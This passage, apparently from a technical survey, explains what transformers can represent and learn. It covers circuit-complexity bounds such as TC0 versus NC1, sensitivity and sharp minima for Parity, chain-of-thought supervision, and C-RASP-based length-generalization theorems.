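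Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all positions at once, which makes it fast to train at huge scale but allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1

The bound excludes a task only if the task lies outside TC0, and for most interesting tasks nobody has proved that. Merrill and Sabharwal list several tasks that transformers cannot solve exactly on large inputs, but nearly all of these limits depend on a conjecture. For example, the limit on solving systems of linear equations holds if TC0 differs from P, and the limit on testing whether a logical formula has a solution holds if TC0 differs from NP. The limit on computing the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, does not depend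 on a conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a strictly uniform version of TC0, and according to Altabaa and colleagues the most recent proofs place transformers inside that version.

If TC0 differs from NC1, as conjectured, there are simple tasks that no transformer with logarithmic precision can do in a single pass for sequences of every length. One example is keeping track of five cups in a row while somebody swaps two of them at a time. A finite-state automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can do this for any number of swaps, and so can a recurrent network. But David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this kind of task is as hard as anything in NC1. The task belongs to the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, yet Dyck-2, from the next level up, is in TC0. This partly explains why transformers fit that hierarchy so badly.

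In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues still treated the difference between TC0 and NC1 as a conjecture, and two results from the following month did not settle it. Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that this result does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) shows that some problem in AC0 needs slightly more than a linear number of two-input gates. A proof separating TC0 from NC1 would have to rule out fixed-depth threshold circuits of every polynomial size. The claim that transformers cannot track the cups is therefore well supported, but it depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

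### Hard and soft attention

Many upper bounds apply to a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. A hard-attention head can check whether all the bits in a string are 1 by looking for a 0 anywhere in it, but it cannot take the average needed to compute Majority.

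Hard-attention transformers have limits much lower than TC0. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that if each position can attend only to earlier ones, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that need no periodic counting. A star-free rule can require that some 1 comes before some 0, but not that the number of 1s is odd. Without the restriction to earlier positions, hard-attention transformers still stay within AC0, so neither kind can compute Parity or Majority.

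Chiang and Cholak's transformer does not contradict these theorems, because it uses soft attention in both layers, first to measure the fraction of 1s and then to compare odd positions with even ones. The TC0 bound lets the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the input length. With a fixed number of digits, soft-attention transformers are limited to AC0. So whether a transformer "can represent" Parity depends on the kind of attention and the numerical precision assumed. Actual transformers fall between these idealizations. They use soft attention, and their numbers typically have 16 or 32 bits however long the input is, as Merrill and Sabharwal note. The base-2 logarithm of the input length is roughly the same size, at 11 for 2,048 symbols and about 20 for a million.

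### Seven theories

Altabaa and colleagues collected seven theories of what transformers can do and worked out what each predicts for 19 tasks. They labeled each task "easy" or "hard" by each theory's own criterion, and proved new results where existing ones didn't settle the label. The labels for two tasks, Majority and Parity, are enough to divide the seven theories into four groups.

| Theory | Picture of the transformer | Proved relation to transformers | Majority | Parity |
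|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head copies from one earlier position | Exact match under hard attention | Hard | Hard |
| AC0 | Each head copies from one position anywhere | Upper bound under hard attention | Hard | Hard |
| TC0 | Soft attention, limited precision | Upper bound | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Counts of earlier symbols | Lower bound | Easy | Hard |
| MPC | Many machines exchanging messages | Upper bound; lower bound with caveats | Easy | Easy |
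| BAPO | A small summary and a few retrieved symbols | None | Hard | Easy |
| Sensitivity | Weights that training must be able to reach | Concerns learning only | Easy | Hard |

C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate into transformers, can compare counts but cannot determine whether a count is odd. The sensitivity theory, which concerns training, predicts trouble with Parity because flipping any bit changes the answer. "Easy" in the theory's row means only that it predicts no such trouble.

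Massively parallel computation (MPC) is a model of large computer clusters. Each machine holds a small part of the input, can perform any computation on that part, and exchanges a limited amount of data with the others in each round. A round corresponds roughly to a layer of attention. MPC is the most permissive of the seven theories because it places no limit on the computation inside a machine. Under MPC, as under TC0, 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy, compared with only eight under the star-free theory.

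BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) measures how much information has to cross a cut in the string. The part before the cut may send a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of individual symbols. Parity needs only a one-bit summary, which records whether the count so far is even or odd. Majority needs a summary that holds the count itself, and its size grows with the string. Parity is therefore within BAPO's limits and Majority is not, which is the opposite of the C-RASP results.

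The theories also conflict over retrieval. The star-free theory and C-RASP predict that reporting the item at a given place in a list is hard, while the other five predict that it is easy. C-RASP cannot look up a symbol by its content, so a task can be possible in C-RASP but require an impractically large program. Altabaa and colleagues proved that, for one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2^m/m, while a single soft-attention head needs a width proportional only to m. At m = 20, these sizes are about 52,000 and 20, up to constant factors. Width also needs an upper limit, because a transformer whose vectors grow with the input can collect the whole string at one position and have the small network there do all the computation.

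For a few tasks, all of the seven theories that apply make the same prediction. They predict that it is easy to check whether every bit is 1, or whether brackets nested to a limited depth are correctly matched, and hard to determine whether a path joins two points in a graph. Three of the predictions that the path task is hard depend on a conjecture being true.

### What each kind of proof licenses

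"Easy" and "hard" mean different things depending on whether a theory gives an upper or a lower bound on what transformers can represent. TC0 is an upper bound, so calling Parity easy for TC0 means only that the bound does not rule it out. C-RASP is a lower bound, and calling Parity hard for C-RASP means only that no C-RASP program can be translated into weights that compute it. Chiang and Cholak constructed such weights another way, which is consistent with both labels.

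An upper bound can rule out an explanation of what a transformer did. Suppose a transformer answers questions about the five cups in a single pass, and someone proposes that it has a rule that works for any number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no setting of the weights could implement such a rule, so we can reject the explanation without inspecting the network.

But Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. The theorem sets no threshold for "large enough", so a transformer could track the cups correctly through twenty swaps, or get most long sequences right, without violating any bound. The theorem also assumes a single pass, so it does not cover a model that writes out intermediate text and reads it back (a chain of thought). If such a model tracks the cups over very long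 sequences while writing down each new order, the bound is no reason to doubt that it followed the rule.

A lower bound does not constrain explanations of a trained network to the same degree. Chiang and Cholak's proof shows that a two-layer transformer could find the parity of 1011 by marking position 3 and testing whether that position is odd. This refutes the objection that no transformer could work this way, but it gives no reason to think that a transformer that learned from examples contains anything like that mark, even if it also answers "odd".

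Training results can also give evidence about expressive capacity. Merrill and Sabharwal propose training a transformer on a problem that theorists believe to be in NC1 but not in TC0. If the transformer generalized perfectly to harder instances than any in training, that would be a hint, though not a proof, that the problem is in TC0 after all.

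## Why training can miss a solution that exists

Training can miss suitable weights for a task even when the architecture has them and the training and test strings all have the same length. The weights may occupy a region so small that gradient steps rarely land in it, or finding them may take more computing time than is available. A wrong network may also score better on the training objective, so that even a perfect search would not select the right one. Giving the network more than the final answers during training can sometimes remove the obstacle.

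### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function f at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of bits of x that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^n strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2^n) · Σ_x s(x, f)

Three bits give only eight strings to check. The last column is for the task of reporting just the first bit.

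| Number of 1s | Strings | Sensitivity of Parity | Sensitivity of Majority | Sensitivity of "first bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the eight strings | | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of Parity on strings of n bits is n. Majority is sensitive only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Among strings of 101 bits, about 16 percent have 50 or 51 ones, and each of these has sensitivity 51. The rest have sensitivity zero. Majority's average sensitivity is therefore about 8 at this length, compared with 101 for Parity, and it grows in proportion to the square root of n.

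Average sensitivity also measures how far a function depends on many bits jointly. If bits and answers take the values +1 and −1, Parity is the product of all the bits, and Majority on three bits is

½·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

If we square each coefficient, multiply each square by the number of bits in its term and add the results, we get 3 · ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5, the same average as in the table. A function with high average sensitivity has much of its weight on products of many bits.

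### Sharp minima

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue in three steps that transformers struggle to learn Parity because of the shape of the loss around a solution.

1. Because attention takes averages, a single flipped bit has an effect of order 1/n, which the network must amplify if the flip is to reverse the answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, differences grow a thousandfold.
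2. Let B be the product, over the layers, of the largest enlargement in each layer. Let C be a constant that grows with the size of the weights, and H the number of attention heads per layer. Then the average of B² over all strings satisfies C · E[B²] ≥ as_n(f)/√(n log n) − H/n. For Parity the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require larger weights or more enlargement. For Majority it does not grow.
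3. Dividing by a number close to zero is fragile. A small random change to the weights shifts every entry of the vector slightly, and the standard deviation stays at 0.001 only if those shifts happen to cancel. If it rises to 0.01, the enlargement drops from 1,000 to 100 and the network loses most of its sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. Let S(ρ, n) be the average squared change in output on strings of length n when the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. If the answers are +1 and −1, then as n grows, and however small ρ is, S(ρ, n) is at least as_n(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For Parity this bound is close to 1. For comparison, a network that output 0 for every string would have a squared error of 1. For Majority the bound falls to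 zero, so the theorem does not predict large changes in output.

A solution to Parity therefore lies in a narrow minimum of the loss. Gradient training takes finite steps and tends to settle in flatter regions. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that a small change to one weight of their hand-built transformer greatly increased its loss, and the theorem extends this fragility to every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function. But the theorem describes the loss landscape, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that they did not prove anything about how training moves through it. The theorem also concerns transformers in which every position attends to the whole input, in the limit of very long strings.

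Their experiments support this picture at short lengths. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each task and length. The solutions for Parity grew steadily sharper with string length, while those for Majority and "first bit" were orders of magnitude less sharp and hardly changed. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit Parity, the loss dropped suddenly to zero just as the sharpness shot up, as expected if the weights had fallen into a pit. Training can therefore find the pit at 25 bits. The researchers discarded runs that did not converge, so these results don't show how often training reaches such solutions.

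The same bias affects how a network generalizes from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The trained transformers labelled the remaining strings in a way that made the whole function less sensitive than the original. When new transformers were trained on each complete function, the one that learned the less sensitive function reached a flatter minimum.

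### How much room a solution has

Another way to judge whether training will find a solution is to ask how much of the space of possible weights it takes up. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that for Parity the answer is none. They choose the weights at random and require the network to answer with a fixed margin of confidence. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large length N, a transformer of width D with L layers has at least

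N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings at which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at every length fill a region of zero volume. This is a bias of the architecture, and doesn't merely reflect how common insensitive functions are. If one picks a function by flipping a coin for each string, the chance that it has even one such string is only about 63 percent.

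The theorem also rules out "first bit", even though its average sensitivity is only 1, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Yet transformers learn that task reliably at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues explain that the theorem's "sufficiently large" lengths may be longer than any used in practice. For the language model LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives a guaranteed number of about N^59. This exceeds the total number of strings, 2^N, until N passes about 535, so the guarantee cannot hold at shorter lengths.

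The inference from random weights to trained ones is also weaker than the theorem. Kövér and colleagues support it with results that link generalization to the volume of weights that fit the target, and with experiments in which trained transformers kept their bias towards low sensitivity. But gradient training follows the slope of the loss rather than picking weights at random, so it would easily find a small region with a wide slope leading into it. Hahn and Rofin's sharp minima are evidence that Parity lacks such a slope, so the two results are stronger together than either is alone.

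*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the link between sensitivity and loss to the small network that processes each position. To turn a count of 1s into "odd" or "even", that network has to approximate a function that oscillates rapidly, which should make the loss curve more steeply around the solution. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer cannot grow much faster than √n. High sensitivity is therefore beyond the expressive capacity of a single layer, so training can miss a highly sensitive solution only in deeper transformers, where one exists.

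Transformers can fail to learn a task even when its sensitivity is low. Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested transformers on the same input sizes. Of the nine tasks the sensitivity theory covered, its predictions matched the outcome on six, including Parity. The transformers failed to learn the other three, although the theory predicts no difficulty with them. Those three were adding binary numbers and two tasks that involve looking up several entries in a list and combining them.

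Training can also fail because no solution exists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports transformers that could not learn its hardest tasks, which include tracking variables as they swap values, even on data like their training data. As with the five cups, no weights solve such tasks at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ. This cannot explain failures on Parity, because Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that solves it.

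### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

Sharp minima hinder one training method on one architecture, but cryptography supplies functions that defeat every efficient method. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced pseudorandom functions, which anyone holding a secret key can compute quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish a function's outputs from coin flips. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later constructed functions that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute, and that are pseudorandom if certain problems in number theory, such as factoring large integers, are hard. In one version the key is a list of secret numbers, roughly one for each input bit. The circuit multiplies the numbers whose input bits are 1 and raises a fixed base to that product, modulo a large prime.

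It follows that no efficient method can learn everything that small threshold circuits compute:

1. Suppose some efficient method could. Given examples of any such function, it would predict the answers to new strings noticeably better than chance.
2. Give this method examples from an unknown source, which is either a pseudorandom function or a series of coin flips, and check its predictions on fresh strings.
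3. If the source is coin flips, nothing can beat chance on fresh strings. If the source is a pseudorandom function, the method does beat chance.
4. The method therefore tells the two apart efficiently, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptographic assumptions in a similar way in 1989, and their results cover finite-state automata as well as threshold circuits. In all these cases, a small machine with the right settings exists, but no efficient learner can find those settings from examples.

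The argument is about whole classes of functions, so it doesn't establish whether a particular task is learnable. Some finite-state automata are unlearnable in this sense, but the two-state machine for Parity is not one of them. Even if only an unknown subset of the n bits counts, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and a few more than n examples are usually enough to identify the subset. Cryptographic hardness therefore doesn't explain transformers' difficulty with Parity. The argument applies to ordinary layered networks that grow with the input, because they can copy a threshold circuit gate by gate. It doesn't automatically apply to transformers, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they compute.

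Everyday data have no secret key designed to hide their pattern, and a learner may do well without recovering the process that produced them. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* models machine learning as producing probability distributions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, even when the data come from a more complex source.

### The dispute over learning human behaviour

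In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of reduction to reach a much broader conclusion, that creating human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour is infeasible. They grant that a suitable program exists, so their claim is only about finding it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who draws pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, present or future. For a situation s, let B_s be the behaviours a human might show and B the set of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

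Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the situation's description. The margin over chance, ε(n), may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This requirement is very weak, since the method need not succeed every time.

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than chance. The solver must decide which is true. van Rooij and colleagues treat x as a situation and y as a behaviour, run Dr. Ingenia's method on the samples several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. An efficient method for Dr. Ingenia would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which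 is impossible if that problem is intractable. They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys" that fail to approximate human behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the reduction. Hirahara's samples need not resemble human behaviour, so a method could work on human behaviour but fail on those samples, making it useless for solving Hirahara's problem. The proof holds if Dr. Ingenia's method must work for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, as the paper's appendix requires. But then the proof shows only that some easily computed functions are not learnable, which was already well known.

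Guerzhoy also applies the proof to a task that machines have learned. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leaves every step of the proof unchanged, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable. Such tasks are learnable because they have structure and the network's architecture suits it. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same local patterns all over an image. Van Rooij and colleagues had argued that their idealized conditions could only make the engineer's job easier. Guerzhoy answers that replacing human data with an arbitrary distribution may have made the job harder.

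Humans can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble their input like a cipher, and one might try to repair the proof with this fact. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easier if the data include the written steps.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as he acknowledges, doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. A repaired proof would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. The wider criticism by van Rooij and colleagues does not depend on the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the complaint that AI research confuses artifacts with theories of cognition.

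### When a wrong network gets the better score

The correct network isn't always the best one by the measure that training uses. In the cases so far it was the best, and the difficulty was reaching it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) give a counterexample in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They took the language of some number of a's followed by equally many b's and set the weights of an LSTM by hand so that it counted correctly. They then compared this network with trained ones and found that it was not an optimum of the usual training objectives.

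The usual training loss can favor a network that memorizes its training set over the correct one. Suppose a source writes an a, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to add another a or switch to writing an equal number of b's. The correct network gives ab a probability of 1/2, aabb 1/4, aaabbb 1/8, and so on. Suppose also that the training set contains ab three times and aabb once. The loss, in bits, is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the network gives each training string. For the correct network, this is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. A network that has memorized the sample gives ab 3/4 and aabb 1/4, so its loss is only about 3.2. It gives aaabbb a probability of zero, but the loss doesn't penalize this because aaabbb isn't in the training set.

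Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to discourage memorizing, but here it can make matters worse. The gates of an LSTM get close to fully open or fully shut only when their weights are large, so an accurate counter incurs a high penalty. Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that neither this penalty nor other common remedies made the correct network an optimum, but an objective based on minimum description length did. This objective is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using it. Memorizing the four strings shortens the encoded data by 1.8 bits, but the extra weights take far more bits than that to write down.

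In 2025 Abudy and colleagues, in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect weights, so the search for a solution could not be what failed. Standard training still moved the networks away from those weights, with or without a regularization penalty, which shows that the objective was at fault. Minimum description length is hard to use as a replacement objective because the number of bits needed to write down a network changes in jumps, so gradient training has no slope to follow.

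Parity can have the same problem if a correct network is not confident enough. On strings of 1,000 bits, Chiang and Cholak's transformer without layer normalization has a loss of 0.6931464, while a network that always gives both answers equal probability has a loss of 0.6931472. A network that memorized a few training strings and gave both answers equal probability on the rest would have a lower training loss than the transformer, even though the transformer is always correct.

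### Teaching the intermediate steps

Whether training finds a solution also depends on what the examples contain. The clearest results concern a harder variant of Parity, in which only k of the n bits count and the learner doesn't know which ones. If n is 30 and k is 15, there are 155,117,520 possible sets of bits that count. Any smaller group of bits gives no information about the answer, because its parity matches the answer for exactly half of all strings.

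Gradient training is poorly suited to finding the right set. With a squared-error loss, the slope for a weight w depends on the hidden set only through the average of f(x) · ∂T(x)/∂w, where f is the right answer and T is the network's output. The parities of different sets are uncorrelated with one another, so ∂T/∂w cannot correlate strongly with many of them. On average over the possible sets, the squared correlation between ∂T/∂w and the right parity is at most one 155-millionth of the mean square of ∂T/∂w. The slopes for different hidden sets are therefore almost the same, and rounding errors easily hide the difference. This argument gives no bound for ordinary Parity, where every bit counts and only one set is possible, so the sharp minima must explain the difficulty there.

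The teacher can also reveal the parity of two of the relevant bits, then the parity of that result with another relevant bit, and so on. The first step requires the learner to pick out one pair of bits among 435. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2023) that this kind of supervision makes the task learnable for a recurrent network. Their result covers any task that breaks down into a manageable number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier ones.

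*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended this to a one-layer transformer. Without intermediate supervision, any gradient method with finite precision needs a very large number of steps to learn parity. A single gradient update is enough if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the network receives the correct earlier results at each stage of training. The network can also learn efficiently from its own earlier results if it can use extra data to check them.

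Sensitivity also offers an explanation for ordinary Parity. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each answer depends only on the previous answer and the current bit, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved that sensitivity at each step also stays bounded for any finite-state automaton simulated this way. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, its minima stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

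In these comparisons, writing out the steps gives the network both more labels to learn from and more sequential computation. A one-layer transformer needs the extra computation, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues' result means that no weights would let it compute Parity on long strings in a single pass. Such weights do exist for deeper transformers, so at least part of the benefit there must come from easier learning.

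In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects by keeping the machine's intermediate steps the same and varying only the training data. For machines that repeatedly apply one threshold rule, learning is tractable when the examples show the steps but, assuming threshold circuits are hard to learn, intractable when they show only the question and the final answer.

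## Theorems on generalizing to longer inputs

Transformers can perform some tasks on inputs much longer than any they trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols counted almost perfectly on sequences of 150. Transformers also generalized well to longer inputs when sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings with no repeated symbols. They failed to generalize on addition, on copying strings that repeat symbols, and on Parity, where accuracy was no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than those in training.

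To explain this split, Zhou and colleagues devised RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it may not do arithmetic with positions, such as halving them to find the middle of the string. The researchers conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if it meets three conditions:

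1. A single setting of the weights solves the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program describes that solution.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

The first condition concerns expressive capacity, and the other two concern which solution training produces. In the simplest version, training tends to produce the shortest program that fits the data. Variety in the data mattered for counting, since networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program's.

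### C-RASP

Nobody could prove the conjecture in this form, because RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned to C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced earlier that year. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which has a value at every position i of the string. The value is either true or false, or a whole number. A line may

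- test which symbol stands at position i,
- combine earlier true-or-false lines with "and" or "not",
- count the positions up to and including i at which an earlier line is true,
- add or subtract counts, or choose between two counts,
- compare two counts.

The answer is the value of the last line at the last position. Majority needs only three lines:

ones(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 1

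zeros(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a 0

answer(i) = ones(i) > zeros(i)

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| answer | true | false | true | true |

A transformer can imitate the counting lines by averaging over the earlier positions. In the Dyck-1 program, one line marks each position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and another counts the marks. The program accepts if there are no marks and the totals of opening and closing brackets are equal at the end. It has depth two, compared with depth one for the Majority program, because it counts a condition that itself depends on counts.

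No C-RASP program computes Parity, as strings made up entirely of 1s show. In such a string, the number of 1s rises by one at each position and the number of 0s stays at zero, so sums and differences of these counts change at a steady rate. A comparison between two such quantities may change near the start of the string but eventually keeps the same value. A count of the positions where the comparison is true therefore also ends up changing at a steady rate, and the same reasoning applies to each later line of the program. So the program must give the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, but the correct answer alternates between "odd" and "even" with each added 1.

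Huang and colleagues also allow two kinds of positional test. A periodic test can check whether a position is odd or even, and a local test can check, for example, the symbol just before position i. With a periodic test, a program can handle strings of only 1s, because the position of the last symbol gives their number. It still cannot compute Parity. If 0s separate the 1s so that the distance from each 1 to the next is a multiple of every period in the program, the positional tests give the same results at every 1, and the answer settles as before.

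### The idealized learner

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner, a mathematical stand-in for training. For each length n, the learner works as follows.

1. The candidates are all transformers for inputs of up to n symbols that have finite precision and whose positional encodings have the same effect wherever in the window the input starts.
2. The learner receives the correct output for every string of up to n/2 symbols and discards all candidates that get any of them wrong.
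3. It gives each remaining candidate T a complexity score R(T). The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the bits of precision, measures of the size of the weights, and a term that penalizes position-based attention to distant symbols.
4. It chooses a candidate T_n whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

If the task has a C-RASP program, with or without positional tests, then for every n above some length N₀, T_n is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, even though the learner saw only strings of up to n/2 symbols.

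The proof works because there are only finitely many simple algorithms. Suppose a correct solution scores at most 40 for every n. The learner then never has to choose a candidate that scores above 41. The score does not limit width, so infinitely many transformers score that low, but Huang and colleagues show that they carry out only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string. Once the training strings are long enough to include such a string for every wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms are left.

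Some tasks have no solution whose score stays bounded. In any solution the guarantee covers, the information from the first half of an input that is used to process the second half fits into a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of each half. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N of them, so it has no such solution. Fitting longer and longer copying examples requires increasingly complex transformers, so the learner never converges on one algorithm. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these transformers succeed at twice the training length, though it doesn't prove that they fail.

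### How long the training strings must be

The theorem doesn't give a value for N₀, which can be large even for very simple programs. One such program accepts a string if 100 times the number of 1s exceeds 101 times the number of 0s. It agrees with Majority on every string of up to 200 bits. The two first differ on strings with 101 ones and 100 zeros, which only Majority accepts. A learner trained only on strings of up to 200 bits can't tell from the data which program is correct, and one biased toward simple programs will choose Majority.

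Chen, Ma and Li gave the first bounds on the training length needed for C-RASP in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025). For depth-one programs whose constants have size at most T, training on strings of length proportional to T² is enough to generalize to longer inputs. For a restricted class of depth-two programs, the sufficient length is T raised to a power that grows with the number of attention heads.

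Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with transformers directly. They showed that for any long string one can construct a shorter one on which two given transformers each behave almost as they do on the long one. For one layer, this mostly means keeping the proportions of the symbols that receive attention. If the two transformers nearly agree on all short strings, they must then nearly agree on long ones too. With finite precision, the sufficient length for one layer is proportional to the larger of

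2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, and |Σ| is the number of different symbols. τ is the reach of local attention, and ε is the tolerated error. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second expression by 64. These lengths are sufficient but may be much longer than necessary.

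No such formula can exist for C-RASP as a whole. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that from depth two onwards, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. For any system of equations between whole numbers, they construct a depth-two program that accepts a string only if its numbers of x's, y's and so on solve the equations. If a computable bound existed, one could test this program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would have to be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equations would have no solution. This would decide whether any such system is solvable, which is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can do that.

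In the worst case, then, the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. Every program still has a sufficient length, which may be short, but the theorem rules out a general method for finding it.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a computable bound exists for transformers with fixed precision. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs require inputs that long. A program that accepts strings with at least 2^20 ones can be small, since 2^20 takes only 21 binary digits to write, yet it behaves like a program that rejects everything on strings shorter than about a million symbols. But fixed-precision transformers correspond to a part of C-RASP that can compare counts with constants but not with each other, so they cannot compute majority over strings of unlimited length.

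Two later papers address how many training strings a learner needs as well as how long they must be. An exponential length bound allows a doubly exponential number of strings. For example, there are more than 2^1024 bit strings within a bound of 2^10 symbols. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, showed that the learner needs only a number of strings exponential in the size of the program, because the strings that matter have short descriptions, such as "a million a's, then one b". Their result applies to the fixed-precision part of C-RASP and to all programs of depth one, which include Majority.

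This may explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. A C-RASP program can compute Parity on strings with at most k ones by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Yet transformers fail to generalize on this task even for k = 50. The program needs a separate check for each even number, so its size grows with k, and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k. Testing for more than k ones takes a much shorter program, and the bound for that task grows only polynomially with k. Zetzsche and colleagues found that transformers generalized much better on it. The explanation is plausible but unproved, since an upper bound doesn't show that the restricted Parity task needs that many strings.

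Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined both questions for fixed-precision transformers trained on random strings. Such transformers behave like a machine that moves through a series of stages and can never return to an earlier one. Short strings rarely reach the later stages, so they reveal little about what the machine does there. If C is the largest possible number of stages, K the maximum training length, N the number of training strings and s the number of symbols, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

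1 / (N · Pr[Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C])

where Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 15, the probability is 1 in 32,768 at K = 15 but 57 percent at K = 30. Doubling the length therefore improves the bound as much as multiplying the number of strings by almost 19,000. Once K is well above C, further length gains little.

### Chain of thought and the return of TC0

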